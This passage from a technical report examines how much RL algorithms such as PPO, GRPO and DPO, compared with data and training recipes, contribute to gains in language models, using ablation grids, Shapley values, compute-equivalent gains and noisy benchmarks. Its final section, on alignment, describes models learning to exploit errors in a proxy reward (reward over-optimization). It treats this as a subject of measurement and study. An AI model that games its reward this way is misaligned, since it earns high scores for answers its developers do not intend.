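| New algorithm | 42 | 55 |

Adding the new algorithm to the old baseline raises the score by 2 points, while putting the old algorithm back into the finished recipe lowers it by 5. Both results are correct, because the new algorithm adds 3 points more with the new data than with the old. Statisticians call this an interaction. The algorithm therefore accounts for 13% or 33% of the 15-point gain, depending on the experiment.

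Neither design gives contributions that add up to the total gain. The two changes contribute 2 and 10 points when each is added alone to the baseline, which is 3 less than the total. They account for 5 and 13 points when each is removed alone from the finished recipe, which is 3 more than the total. These two changes reinforce each other, but other changes can overlap. A KL penalty and a small learning rate both keep the policy near its starting point, so either may help a good deal when added alone, and removing either may do little harm because the other still limits how far the policy moves.

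Researchers can add a change to a baseline to see whether it helps in a simple setup that others can copy, or remove it from a finished recipe to see whether the developer still needs it. Many papers instead add each change on top of the last. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) tabulates an example from AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. A model with one billion parameters solved 6.7% of problems before six changes and 12.2% after them. The third change, which labelled problems with tags and difficulty ratings, lowered the rate from 7.7% to 6.8%. The fifth, a form of off-policy learning from example solutions, raised it from 10.6% to 12.4%.

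Each step in such a table measures the effect of a change only in combination with the changes above it, so its size can depend on the order the developers chose. The labels, for example, might have helped if they had been added last. The steps would add up to the total gain in any order, so their sum doesn't show that the table fully accounts for the gain.

### Grids and Shapley values

A full grid, which covers every combination, measures the interaction directly. Researchers who want a single number for each change often use the Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory. It averages a change's contribution over every order in which the changes could arrive:

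$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(P_i\cup\{i\})-v(P_i)\big]$$

Here n is the number of changes, P_i is the set of changes that come before change i in a given order, and v is the score a set of changes produces. The two changes in the invented grid can be made in either order. The algorithm adds 2 points in one order and 5 in the other, for an average of 3.5. The data adds 10 or 13, for an average of 11.5. The two averages add up to 15, so the algorithm's share is 3.5/15, or 23%.

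With two changes, the Shapley value splits the interaction equally between them. That is a convention, and the result depends on what counts as one change. Suppose the new data consists of new prompts and a new filter, neither of which has any effect without the other. If these count as separate changes, there are three changes in total. The algorithm adds 5 points in the third of the orders where it comes last and 2 points in the rest, so its average is 3.0. That is half a point lower than with two changes, although every score is the same.

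Grids also require many training runs, 2ⁿ for n changes. The six contributors listed at the start of this report would take 64 runs, even without repeats to measure noise. Epoch AI avoided these runs in a study of image classification by fitting a statistical model to about a hundred published vision systems and computing Shapley values from its predictions. It attributed about 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. Those shares rely on the model's predicted scores for combinations that nobody trained.

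In RL, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) used grids in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* to test the common belief that clipping gives PPO its advantage over TRPO, an older method that limits each update with an explicit constraint. The standard PPO software also contained nine other modifications that the TRPO baselines lacked, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. Engstrom and colleagues trained simulated walking robots with all 16 combinations of four of these modifications, using five random seeds for each combination and searching for the best learning rate every time.

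They then compared PPO and TRPO, each with and without the modifications, and trained at least 80 agents for each estimate. The modifications affected the final reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did. In this report's terms, most of the modifications belong to the recipe, but one changes the critic's loss and so belongs to the algorithm. The modifications also changed how far the policy moved during training, which the clip is supposed to control. Like the original tests of PPO, the experiment is weak evidence about language models, but it shows how a comparison between two published systems can lead researchers to credit the wrong component.

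### Compute-equivalent gain

Points on different tests are hard to compare. Five points on an easy quiz and five on a competition may represent very different improvements. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert gains into training compute, in four steps:

1. Train a model without the change, using compute C as efficiently as possible, and record its score.
2. Train with the change at the same compute C, and record the new score.
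3. Estimate the compute C′ that training without the change would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

If the old method needs five times the compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. Published results often give only a lower bound. For example, AlphaCode's 300-million-parameter model with all six changes solved 7.5% of problems, more than the billion-parameter model solved with none. The larger model took about six times as much compute to train, so the changes together gave a gain of more than about 6.

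The measured gain depends on the test and the target score. For InstructGPT, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, and none on many others. Epoch AI found that estimates of algorithmic progress in image classification could vary about tenfold depending on whether the target score was easy or hard to reach. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, but it might need an enormous amount to match a recent record.

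RL also makes the gain ambiguous because training now uses large amounts of compute for both pretraining and RL, so the gain can be measured against RL compute alone or against the total. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units and RL takes 5, roughly the ratio for DeepSeek's R1, and a new algorithm reaches the same score with half the RL compute. The gain is 2x measured against RL compute but only 1.02x measured against the total, which falls from 105 units to 102.5. If RL instead takes 170 units, as it did for Reflection's Beam, the same algorithm cuts the total from 270 units to 185, a gain of 1.46x. The same improvement therefore matters more to laboratories that use a larger share of their training compute for RL.

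Davidson and colleagues measure a gain by the extra pretraining compute needed to match it, which gives a different answer again. The estimate, discussed later, that reasoning models are worth about ten times the pretraining compute uses this unit. It covers the whole shift to reasoning, including new data and longer answers, rather than a change of algorithm. In some cases no compute-equivalent gain exists. If the old algorithm levels off at 60 points and the new one reaches 63, no amount of extra compute will bring the old one to 63. This is one reason to fit S-shaped curves to RL runs, as a later section explains.

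### What a grid found for pretraining

In September 2026, researchers published a grid of pretraining experiments, with results reported as compute-equivalent gains. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model design (architecture, optimizer and training schedule) and one public text corpus. The designs run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora run from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. The researchers trained models on combinations of the seven designs and seven corpora, using up to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per model. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, because the usual measure, error in predicting text, isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different corpora.

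At the largest compute budget, better data improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and better model design as much as using 3.7 times. At about a third of that budget, adding one effect for the design and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variance in scores. The remaining 12% comes from interactions and noise, which the researchers can't fully separate because they trained each combination of design and corpus only once.

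They conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, but their compute multipliers fit this less well. If the gains were independent, the multipliers of 12.0 and 3.7 would combine to about 44. Their estimate for both improvements together is a factor of 1.57 a year, which compounds to only about 15 over six years. If data alone accounts for a factor of 12, the newer designs add a factor of only about 1.25. The estimates are noisy, with a reported error range of about 11 to 20 for the combined gain. Even so, the credit each improvement gets again depends on which comes first.

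The researchers also warn against concluding that model design mattered little, since they think its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable. As models grow, gradients explode, memory runs out and training becomes too slow. Mixture-of-experts layers, better-placed normalization and faster attention software eased these problems. Experiments on a grid of small models mostly don't capture that benefit. They may also overstate the value of clean data, since a large model has capacity to spare for poor text.

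The same problem could arise in a grid of RL algorithms. Developers introduced GSPO and score centering largely to keep training stable. An experiment that ends before the older method becomes unstable would measure little gain from them, even if they make it possible to train for ten times as long.

### Gains that depend on scale and on the reference

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), because the size of a gain can change with scale. If the old method reaches a certain score with compute C, the new one reaches it with C/f(C). In the paper's comparison of the transformer with the older LSTM network, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolation gives a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. But a transformer with several later refinements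 improved with scale at almost the same rate as one without them, so those refinements gave about the same gain throughout the tested range.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the gains from the individual changes in the study's ablations would give a factor of 21.7, but together the changes gave 7.9. Multiplying published gains for RL algorithms could likewise overestimate their combined effect, especially where several variants correct the same fault in GRPO.

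The choice of reference can matter even more. The algorithmic advantage of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases. The advantage stays at a factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer. Similarly, ten successive RL algorithms could each beat the original GRPO by a wide margin without any of them improving on the one before.

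Some innovations look useless when first tested. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. It brought no compute-equivalent gain in training a 165-million-parameter model, but became important once models grew large enough for memory to be a limit. Josephson's team did not test RL. Josephson expects gains in post-training to depend on compute differently, because post-training experiments often use smaller models and many more runs.

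### Baselines and answer formats

Even a well-designed comparison overstates the gain from RL if its baseline is too low. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on RL for language models and found that most reported lower accuracy for the model before RL than official figures or standardized tests did. In several cases, the model scored lower after RL than the starting model did when tested correctly. Likely causes of the low baselines included the wrong prompt format, software that failed to recognize correct answers, unsuitable sampling temperatures (which control how random the model's choices are) and limits that cut answers short.

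*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 28.8 points. It also reported a gain of 21.4 points from training with random rewards. The paper gave the model's starting score as about 49%, but a standardized evaluation of the same model gave 64.3%. Measured from the higher score, the gains are roughly 14 and 6 points.

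This correction is imperfect because it compares a starting score from one testing setup with a final score from another. If the better setup also raised the trained model's score by 15 points, the original gain would stand. Chandak and colleagues could not retest the trained models, which had not been released. Other evidence suggests the correction is about right. When a different team tested the same starting model and three RL-trained versions of it in one setup, the gains were 12 to 15 points. RL had probably already taught the trained models to answer in a format the checker could read.

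Learning a format is a real change in behaviour, but a few examples in the prompt can often produce the same change. Format learning also distorts comparisons between algorithms. If any reasonable algorithm teaches the format within the first hundred steps, most of the measured gain comes from using RL at all, and two algorithms that differ in how well they teach reasoning will look nearly equal.

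Tuning causes a similar problem, because researchers usually know their own method better than the baseline and try more settings for it. Switching algorithms, for example to GRPO, can also change the size of the updates, so a learning rate tuned for one algorithm may not suit the other. Engstrom and colleagues therefore searched for the best learning rate separately for every configuration, which multiplies the number of training runs in the grid.

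### Noise and small tests

The standardized scores come from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues' *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). They tested published models in the same setup and ran each of the small tests ten times. The 2024 AIME has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Across nine models and three tests, the standard deviation between runs of the same model ranged from 5 to 15 points when only the random seed for sampling changed. Changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15%, and running the same model on different computer clusters moved it by up to 8%.

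These figures make small differences very hard to detect. If a score has a standard deviation of 5 points from run to run, researchers need about 100 test runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point advantage at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 16 to detect a 5-point advantage. Repeated testing also leaves two other sources of error. The questions are a small sample of possible questions, and the model comes from a single training run that might have turned out differently with another seed, so researchers comparing two algorithms have to repeat the training too.

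Several published gains shrank or disappeared in the new tests. The table shows average accuracy in percent and, for the AIME, the standard deviation across runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 |
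| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (starting model) | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the three models and found gains of 0.2 to 2.6 points on the 2024 AIME, which they could not distinguish from noise. Among the models trained from R1-Distill 1.5B, they found that only DeepScaleR had robust gains across the tests. The two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math improved clearly on MATH-500.

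None of these rows isolates the effect of an algorithm, because the models also differ in their training problems, length limits and compute. Open-RS and DeepScaleR both applied GRPO to the same starting model, but Open-RS gained almost nothing while DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on each AIME. At least in this case, the rest of the training recipe made a large difference.

### Contamination and unequal compute

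LIMR and Oat-Zero, which was trained with Dr. GRPO, gained 10 and 7 points on the 2024 AIME but nothing on the 2025 one. Contamination could explain this. The 2024 questions, unlike the 2025 ones, were public before Qwen2.5-Math came out, so the model may have seen some of them in pretraining, and RL may have made it better at recalling the answers. Alternatively, developers may have chosen among training runs by their 2024 scores, or the 2025 questions may have been too hard for improvements to show. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the pattern as overfitting, a term that covers the first two explanations.

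Using the same base model for both algorithms does not fully solve this problem, because one may reinforce the model's existing preferences more strongly than the other. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with two equally good choices. REINFORCE favoured neither, as a sound algorithm should, while GRPO drifted towards whichever choice the starting policy already preferred. On a contaminated test, where the preferred answer is often a memorised correct one, this drift would raise the score without any new reasoning ability.

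Comparisons also need a common measure of computing resources. Because of dynamic sampling, DAPO can need almost twice as many rollouts as GRPO to fill a batch with hard problems, so a comparison over 1,000 updates would give DAPO far more computing time. To make the comparison fair, a researcher could let GRPO run for longer or use larger groups. Counting only rollouts would understate the resources PPO uses, because its critic takes extra memory and computation. The most efficient algorithm can differ depending on whether updates, rollouts or chip-hours are held equal, so a claim that one algorithm is more efficient should specify the unit.

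### Why results don't add up to a ranking

Vinitsky (2026) argues in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* that better statistics would not settle which algorithm is best. Vinitsky attributes the continued heavy use of PPO variants, a decade after PPO's invention, to the lack of an agreed procedure for turning benchmark results into a ranking of algorithms. Better algorithms may therefore exist, on this view, without anyone having good reason to adopt them.

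The argument starts from the claim that every paper on an RL algorithm is implicitly about generalization. People mostly care whether an improvement on Atari games or grade-school math will carry over to some other problem, which the paper can't specify. This was less of a difficulty in computer vision because its standard test, the ImageNet collection of photographs, resembled the tasks people wanted to solve. RL is supposed to work on any problem, and no single benchmark can resemble them all. Readers who see a new algorithm win on a few benchmarks learn little about how it would do on their own problem, so they take the idea and ignore the numbers.

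PPO has succeeded in games, robotics and language models, which gives people confidence that it will work again. By contrast, Vinitsky notes that newer techniques, including GRPO, came into standard use when they accompanied a striking advance in capability. That is weak evidence about the technique itself, which could perform worse than earlier methods on other problems.

Vinitsky proposes testing each algorithm on a very large number of benchmarks and keeping only changes that improve on the previous best under a fixed ranking rule. The main obstacle is the number of training runs required, since even 50 seeds may be too few for a statistically significant result. Fast simulators such as PufferLib make large comparisons practical for games and similar tasks. But they favour algorithms that need many simulated steps and few weight updates, and the chosen benchmarks may not resemble the problems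 people care about.

The argument explains how a better algorithm could go unnoticed, but PPO would also have stayed popular if its successors were only slightly better or no better at all, so we can't tell from its popularity which explanation is right. Vinitsky's point about hidden target problems is also weaker for language models than for RL in general, because developers can test directly on some of the work they want done, such as writing software.

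In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) attempted the kind of comparison Vinitsky has in mind and found that the rankings changed with the size of the model. Li put 51 post-training algorithms into one software framework and compared eight of them on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, in about 240 training runs overall. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) reports a similar problem in RL outside language models. An algorithm's rank with a small amount of training data did not reliably predict its rank with a large amount, and a line of earlier research had drawn incorrect conclusions as a result.

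## How much did PPO matter when the reward came from human preferences?

PPO became the standard algorithm for language models through RLHF, and the success of InstructGPT made it look essential. Optimizing against a reward model after supervised fine-tuning could explain that success, and so could the choice of PPO to do it. The famous early results are mostly evidence about the first explanation. Measuring the contribution of PPO itself requires comparing it with other ways to pursue the same human preferences, such as plain REINFORCE, DPO, or sampling several answers and imitating the best one.

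### What preference training added to supervised fine-tuning

In 2022, OpenAI reported that its contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. But GPT-3 had been through neither SFT nor RL, so these figures reflect the combined effect of both stages.

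Ouyang and colleagues also compared the stages. Plain GPT-3 did worst, a well-designed prompt helped, SFT on the contractors' example answers helped more, and the models trained with PPO did best. RL therefore improved on SFT. For the largest model, it used about twelve times as much compute as SFT (60 petaflop/s-days against 4.9), but under 2% of the compute used for pretraining. The team did not try any other way of optimizing the same reward model, so its results can't show whether PPO was a good choice.

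Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, is closer to a test of PPO's effect. Meta trained its chat model in five rounds, using more than a million human comparisons. Through the fourth round it used only rejection sampling. In this method, the model generates several answers to a prompt and then trains on the one the reward model scores highest, as if it were an SFT example. In the fifth round, Meta applied PPO to a model that rejection sampling had already improved. Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2 above ChatGPT after the third round, before any PPO. Those reward models may have favoured a model trained to score well on them, and Meta kept adding preference data between rounds. This history therefore doesn't isolate PPO's effect either, but it does show that a developer could improve a chat model substantially without PPO.

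How much SFT can achieve alone depends on the answers it imitates. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT. It scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against those of a reference model. More SFT, on the best available answers to about 42,000 prompts, raised the score to 35.8. A version of DPO that used the same answers as the preferred ones, and fresh answers from the model being trained as the rejected ones, reached 37.6, so imitation alone produced 23 of the 25 points gained.

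The similarity has a mathematical explanation. If the rejected answers come from the current model and β is small, their contribution to the DPO gradient nearly cancels, as a baseline's does in REINFORCE. This leaves the SFT gradient on the preferred answers plus a pull towards the reference model. Ordinary DPO, which takes its rejected answers from a fixed dataset, did better than SFT on some other tests. It scored 62.2 against 57.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and 77.4 against 74.1 on instruction following.

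The result also depends on having good answers to copy, and many of the preferred answers in such datasets come from other capable models. A lab training the strongest model available has no stronger model to copy from, so a reward model is more useful there if it can score the better answers that the policy sometimes produces higher than the rest.

### PPO against simpler ways of optimizing the same reward

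PPO uses a critic to reduce noise in its gradients and clipping to prevent destructive updates. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that these problems barely arise when fine-tuning a language model. A pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so its samples vary much less than those of a network that starts from random weights.

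They tested this on two public datasets, one for summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and one of conversations that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. Every method that needed a reward model used the same one. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with reference answers from the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
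|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient (critic kept; no clip or ratio; λ = 1) | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Imitating the best of four answers | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO with four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

PPO did worse than REINFORCE in all three columns, and worse still compared with RLOO. Imitating the best of four answers, which is close to what Meta did in the early rounds of Llama 2, also did better than PPO in all three.

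The method in the second row keeps PPO's critic but drops the clip and the importance ratio and sets λ to 1, which removes the bias from the critic's later forecasts. These changes gained 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points, while removing the critic as well gained only another 0.3 to 3.0. In separate runs, Ahmadian and colleagues found that removing the clip hardly changed the reward, since clipping affected less than 5% of the loss, whereas lowering λ from 1 to 0 steadily reduced the reward. The λ setting is therefore the most likely cause of PPO's lower scores, and anyone using PPO can change it.

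The PPO model trained from Llama also gave unusually short answers, averaging 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE and 104 for DPO. A model that always answers so briefly will lose most comparisons whatever algorithm trained it, and the PPO run was most likely badly tuned.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) supports that reading, because it reports nearly the opposite result from the same dialogue data. Its PPO model, trained from Llama 2 7B, beat the dataset's preferred answers 57% of the time and tied 21%, with GPT-4 again as judge. Its DPO model won 55% and tied 21%. DPO did about as well as in the earlier paper, while PPO went from clearly behind DPO to slightly ahead. When GPT-4 compared the two models directly, it preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%.

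To find what makes PPO work, Xu's team added three changes in turn to a baseline with a batch size of 64. The first, advantage normalization, rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. The second, a larger batch, averages each update over more rollouts. The third slowly moves the reference model in the KL penalty toward the current policy, so the penalty no longer ties the policy to its starting point.

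| Training | Dialogue (reward-model score) | APPS, introductory problems (pass@5, %) | CodeContests (pass@1k, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6 | 12.0 |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 | 15.4 |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 21.4 |

APPS and CodeContests are collections of programming problems, and pass@5 is the share of problems for which at least one of five sampled programs is correct. On the introductory APPS problems, PPO can halve the SFT model's pass@5 or raise it by six points. Some of that difference comes from batch size, which is part of the training recipe rather than the algorithm.

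The code results are only indirect evidence about human preferences, since the reward there came from test cases. On dialogue, all three changes together moved the score by only 0.012, and even the baseline scored far above DPO's 0.611. The changes therefore can't explain why PPO did so badly in *Back to Basics*, which leaves λ or some other setting as the explanation. PPO didn't always beat SFT on code, either. With the smallest model, which had 7 billion parameters, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems and SFT solved 30.0%.

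Lambert writes in his textbook that many of these algorithms can be tuned to fit a specific task, which could explain why two teams reached opposite conclusions from the same dataset. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) covers SFT, reward and PPO models for the same summarization task at three sizes, with four random seeds each, which gives a sense of how much results vary by chance.

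### Fresh answers or a fixed dataset

A performance gap between PPO and DPO could come from their formulas or their training data, since normally only PPO learns from answers the model has just generated.

Xu and colleagues give an example of how DPO can go wrong on fixed data. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the reference model gives the first two a probability of one half each and never produces the third. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. If the trained policy gives those two answers probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is smallest when b is zero, whatever a is. A policy that gives the first answer 10% and the unseen third answer 90% therefore minimizes the loss. PPO would not learn this policy, because the KL penalty rules out answers that the reference model never gives. Real language models give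 every answer some probability, so the problem is milder in practice, but DPO can still shift probability towards answers that no one has compared.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) has the cleanest comparison of training on fresh answers with training on fixed ones. Both versions used the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO that works with either kind of data. The offline version learned from a fixed set of answer pairs. The online version generated new pairs with the current policy, and a preference model trained on that same fixed set chose the winner of each. A larger model with 11 billion parameters stood in for the human judges throughout, so the true winner was always known.

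The team compared policies at equal KL distance from the SFT model to account for the harm from over-optimizing an imperfect reward, which a later section covers. Online training did better than offline training at most distances and reached a higher peak on all four tasks, even though the team had searched over settings for the offline version and barely tuned the online one.

They then tested possible explanations for the gap. One was that online training uses more varied answers, so they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. This hardly helped, except on one task built from Chatbot Arena conversations, where it nearly closed the gap. Another was that the fixed answers were too poor, but training offline on pairs from the finished online policy, whose answers were very good, also gave low win rates. Offline training did improve when the data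 was close to what the starting policy itself would write, which imitates the first stage of online training. A model seems to learn most from judgments on answers it is currently likely to give.

The offline policies were better than the online ones at identifying which of two answers in the dataset was preferred (60–70% accuracy against less than 50%), but they wrote worse answers. This gap in answer quality persisted with a different type of loss and with larger models, though most of the experiments used policies of only 770 million parameters.

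Both versions used the same loss, so by the narrow definition they used the same algorithm. Much of PPO's lead over DPO may therefore have little to do with PPO's update rule. Xu's dialogue results fit this explanation. Running DPO in rounds, with a reward model labelling new answers each time, raised its score from 0.611 to 0.678, about three-fifths of the way to PPO's 0.718. The programming results are harder to explain this way, because the same iterative DPO scored below the SFT model at every size, while PPO improved on SFT at two of the three sizes.

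### A search over seventeen algorithms

In all these comparisons, each team had tuned only a few methods. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tried to fix that in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, with more than 3,500 training runs at Google. They covered 17 algorithms by their own count, from PPO and GRPO to methods that had rarely been used on language models. For each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three settings. The model had 2 billion parameters, and the tasks were again TL;DR and Anthropic's dialogues.

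These are some of the win rates against the SFT model, in percent, with a 7-billion-parameter model as judge:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| DPO, on fresh answers | 69 | 69 |
| Imitating the best of several answers | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

REINFORCE with a baseline beat PPO by about ten points on both tasks, which agrees with the findings of Ahmadian and colleagues. Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, collecting new preferences during training, so both DPO and REINFORCE learned from fresh answers. The two methods then reached the same win rates despite their very different losses.

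This experiment can't reliably measure smaller differences. Each win rate was measured on 200 prompts, with a standard error of about 3.4 points, so GRPO's lead on summaries could be chance. The judge was also right only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, even a model that always gave the better answer would win only about 70% of comparisons. GRPO won 75%, either by chance or because the judge's errors favoured something about its style.

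The search may also have put PPO at a disadvantage, because it covered the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and the sampling temperature but left out λ and the batch size, which earlier work had found to matter. A wide search with a few values per method measures how well each algorithm performs with little tuning, which is what most practitioners want to know, and PPO performs poorly by that measure. Such a search doesn't show how well PPO would perform after a team had spent months working on it.

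This evidence contradicts the older view that PPO was the reason RLHF worked. Optimizing a reward model on fresh answers, generated by the model during training, clearly helps. But in neither of the two studies that ran both PPO and REINFORCE with the same reward model did PPO's critic and clipping improve on REINFORCE. The strongest evidence for PPO comes from comparisons with offline DPO, where PPO also has the advantage of fresh answers.

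### Better data against a better algorithm

The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 2.5 project, from 2024, was the fullest attempt to compare the algorithm's effect with the effects of the other parts of preference training. The team started from one 13-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT, then varied the preference data, the algorithm (DPO or PPO), the reward model, and the prompts used in PPO training.

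"Unpacking DPO and PPO" tested the effect of preference data by training models with DPO on 14 existing datasets. The best results came from synthetic data that covered varied prompts and in which a language model had rated each answer separately on aspects such as helpfulness and honesty. The accuracy of the preferences mattered more than the quality of the answers. Better data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%.

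The team then replaced DPO with PPO on the same data, which improved results by up to 2.5% in math and 1.2% in general domains. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter post by a member of the team, gives the same 1.2 points for the switch and calls the overall numbers "pretty meager". After that, the team could not reliably get further gains. A reward model with 70 billion parameters raised some scores, by up to 5% in math, but left others unchanged. Adding more reasoning prompts to PPO's training didn't reliably improve reasoning either. The models scored well on AlpacaEval but remained "extremely yappy", according to Interconnects.

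The team ranked data first, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. Each "up to" figure, such as 8 for data and 1.2 or 2.5 for PPO, is the largest gain found in some category, and the categories differ, so the figures can't be read as shares of the total gain. In math, the figure for a larger reward model is twice that for PPO, but the team still ranked the algorithm higher because the reward model's gain did not carry over to other skills.

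The team also had 14 datasets to choose from and only two algorithms, and having more options tends to widen the gap between the best and the worst. If all 14 datasets were equally good and each score had random noise with a standard deviation of one point, the best would still beat the worst by 3.4 points on average, while two equally good algorithms would differ by about 1.1. The gap between datasets also depends on how bad the worst one is, and a dataset can be arbitrarily bad.

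The order of the changes matters here too, because the team switched to PPO only after picking the best data, and PPO might have gained more than 1.2 points on worse data. In safety training by Xu and colleagues, DPO produced safe answers 55% of the time when run directly on a general-purpose SFT model. Extra SFT on safe answers and a stricter selection of preference pairs raised this to 96%. PPO reached 99.5% from the original starting point without either step, and its answers were more helpful. PPO's lead in safety was therefore about 44 points over DPO without the extra data work and about four points over DPO with it.

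The 1.2-point difference between PPO and DPO includes the effects of the reward model and of new answers generated during training, neither of which DPO had. PPO's update rule alone could well have contributed less.

Later work also found that preference data matters a great deal. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to sort the answers to each prompt into five levels of quality, then varied one side of the DPO pairs at a time. When the rejected answer was always the worst one, improving the preferred answer from the second-lowest level to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the preferred answer was always the best one, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 as the quality of the rejected answer varied. This is in slight tension with the Tülu 2.5 finding that accurate preferences matter more than good answers. The two findings are compatible if accurate labels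 are what put the good answers on the preferred side.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five public datasets on eight models, using the same DPO settings throughout. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the average over 14 benchmarks rose from 50.1 after SFT to between 50.2 and 54.0, depending on the dataset. The dataset with the smallest average gain contains only programming problems, and it raised one coding score by 13 points while lowering a science reasoning score by 10. In four of the five datasets, 20–30% of the preference labels conflicted with an independent reward model's scores, a rough indication of how many may need correcting.

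The team's own mixture, selected from all five datasets, reached 56.0 with 30% fewer pairs than the best single dataset. Some of that lead may be overfitting to the benchmarks. The team's first mixture fell short on code, math and instruction following, so they added examples of those kinds and retested on the same benchmarks until it no longer fell short.

The gap of almost four points between datasets, or six with the curated mixture, can't be compared directly with the 1.2 points from PPO. Djuhera and colleagues never changed the algorithm, and neither they nor Pan's team trained anything with PPO. Their results support the first half of the Tülu 2.5 ranking, that good data help a lot, but provide no evidence about the second half. Settling that would require testing several algorithms on each of several datasets, with every algorithm learning from fresh answers and tuned with equal care.

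## Does the algorithm affect how well a model is aligned?

An aligned model behaves as its developers and users intend. RL trains the model to maximize a reward, which only approximates what they intend and gives some bad answers high scores. An algorithm that raises the reward faster may improve the model's behaviour sooner, but the model may also learn to exploit the reward's errors sooner.

A training curve can't show whether an algorithm makes a model better aligned or only better at earning reward. For example, *TIER* (2026), which covers models that combine several software tools, compares GRPO, a variant of it and DAPO on the same 8-billion-parameter model. All three reached high reward, so each could learn what the reward measured, but the resulting models may not have behaved equally well. To compare alignment, researchers need a second measure of quality that training never uses.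 They also need to compare algorithms at equal reward, or at an equal distance from the starting policy. Otherwise a slow algorithm will look safe only because it has changed the model less.

### True reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) built the standard version of this experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgments throughout every run was too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

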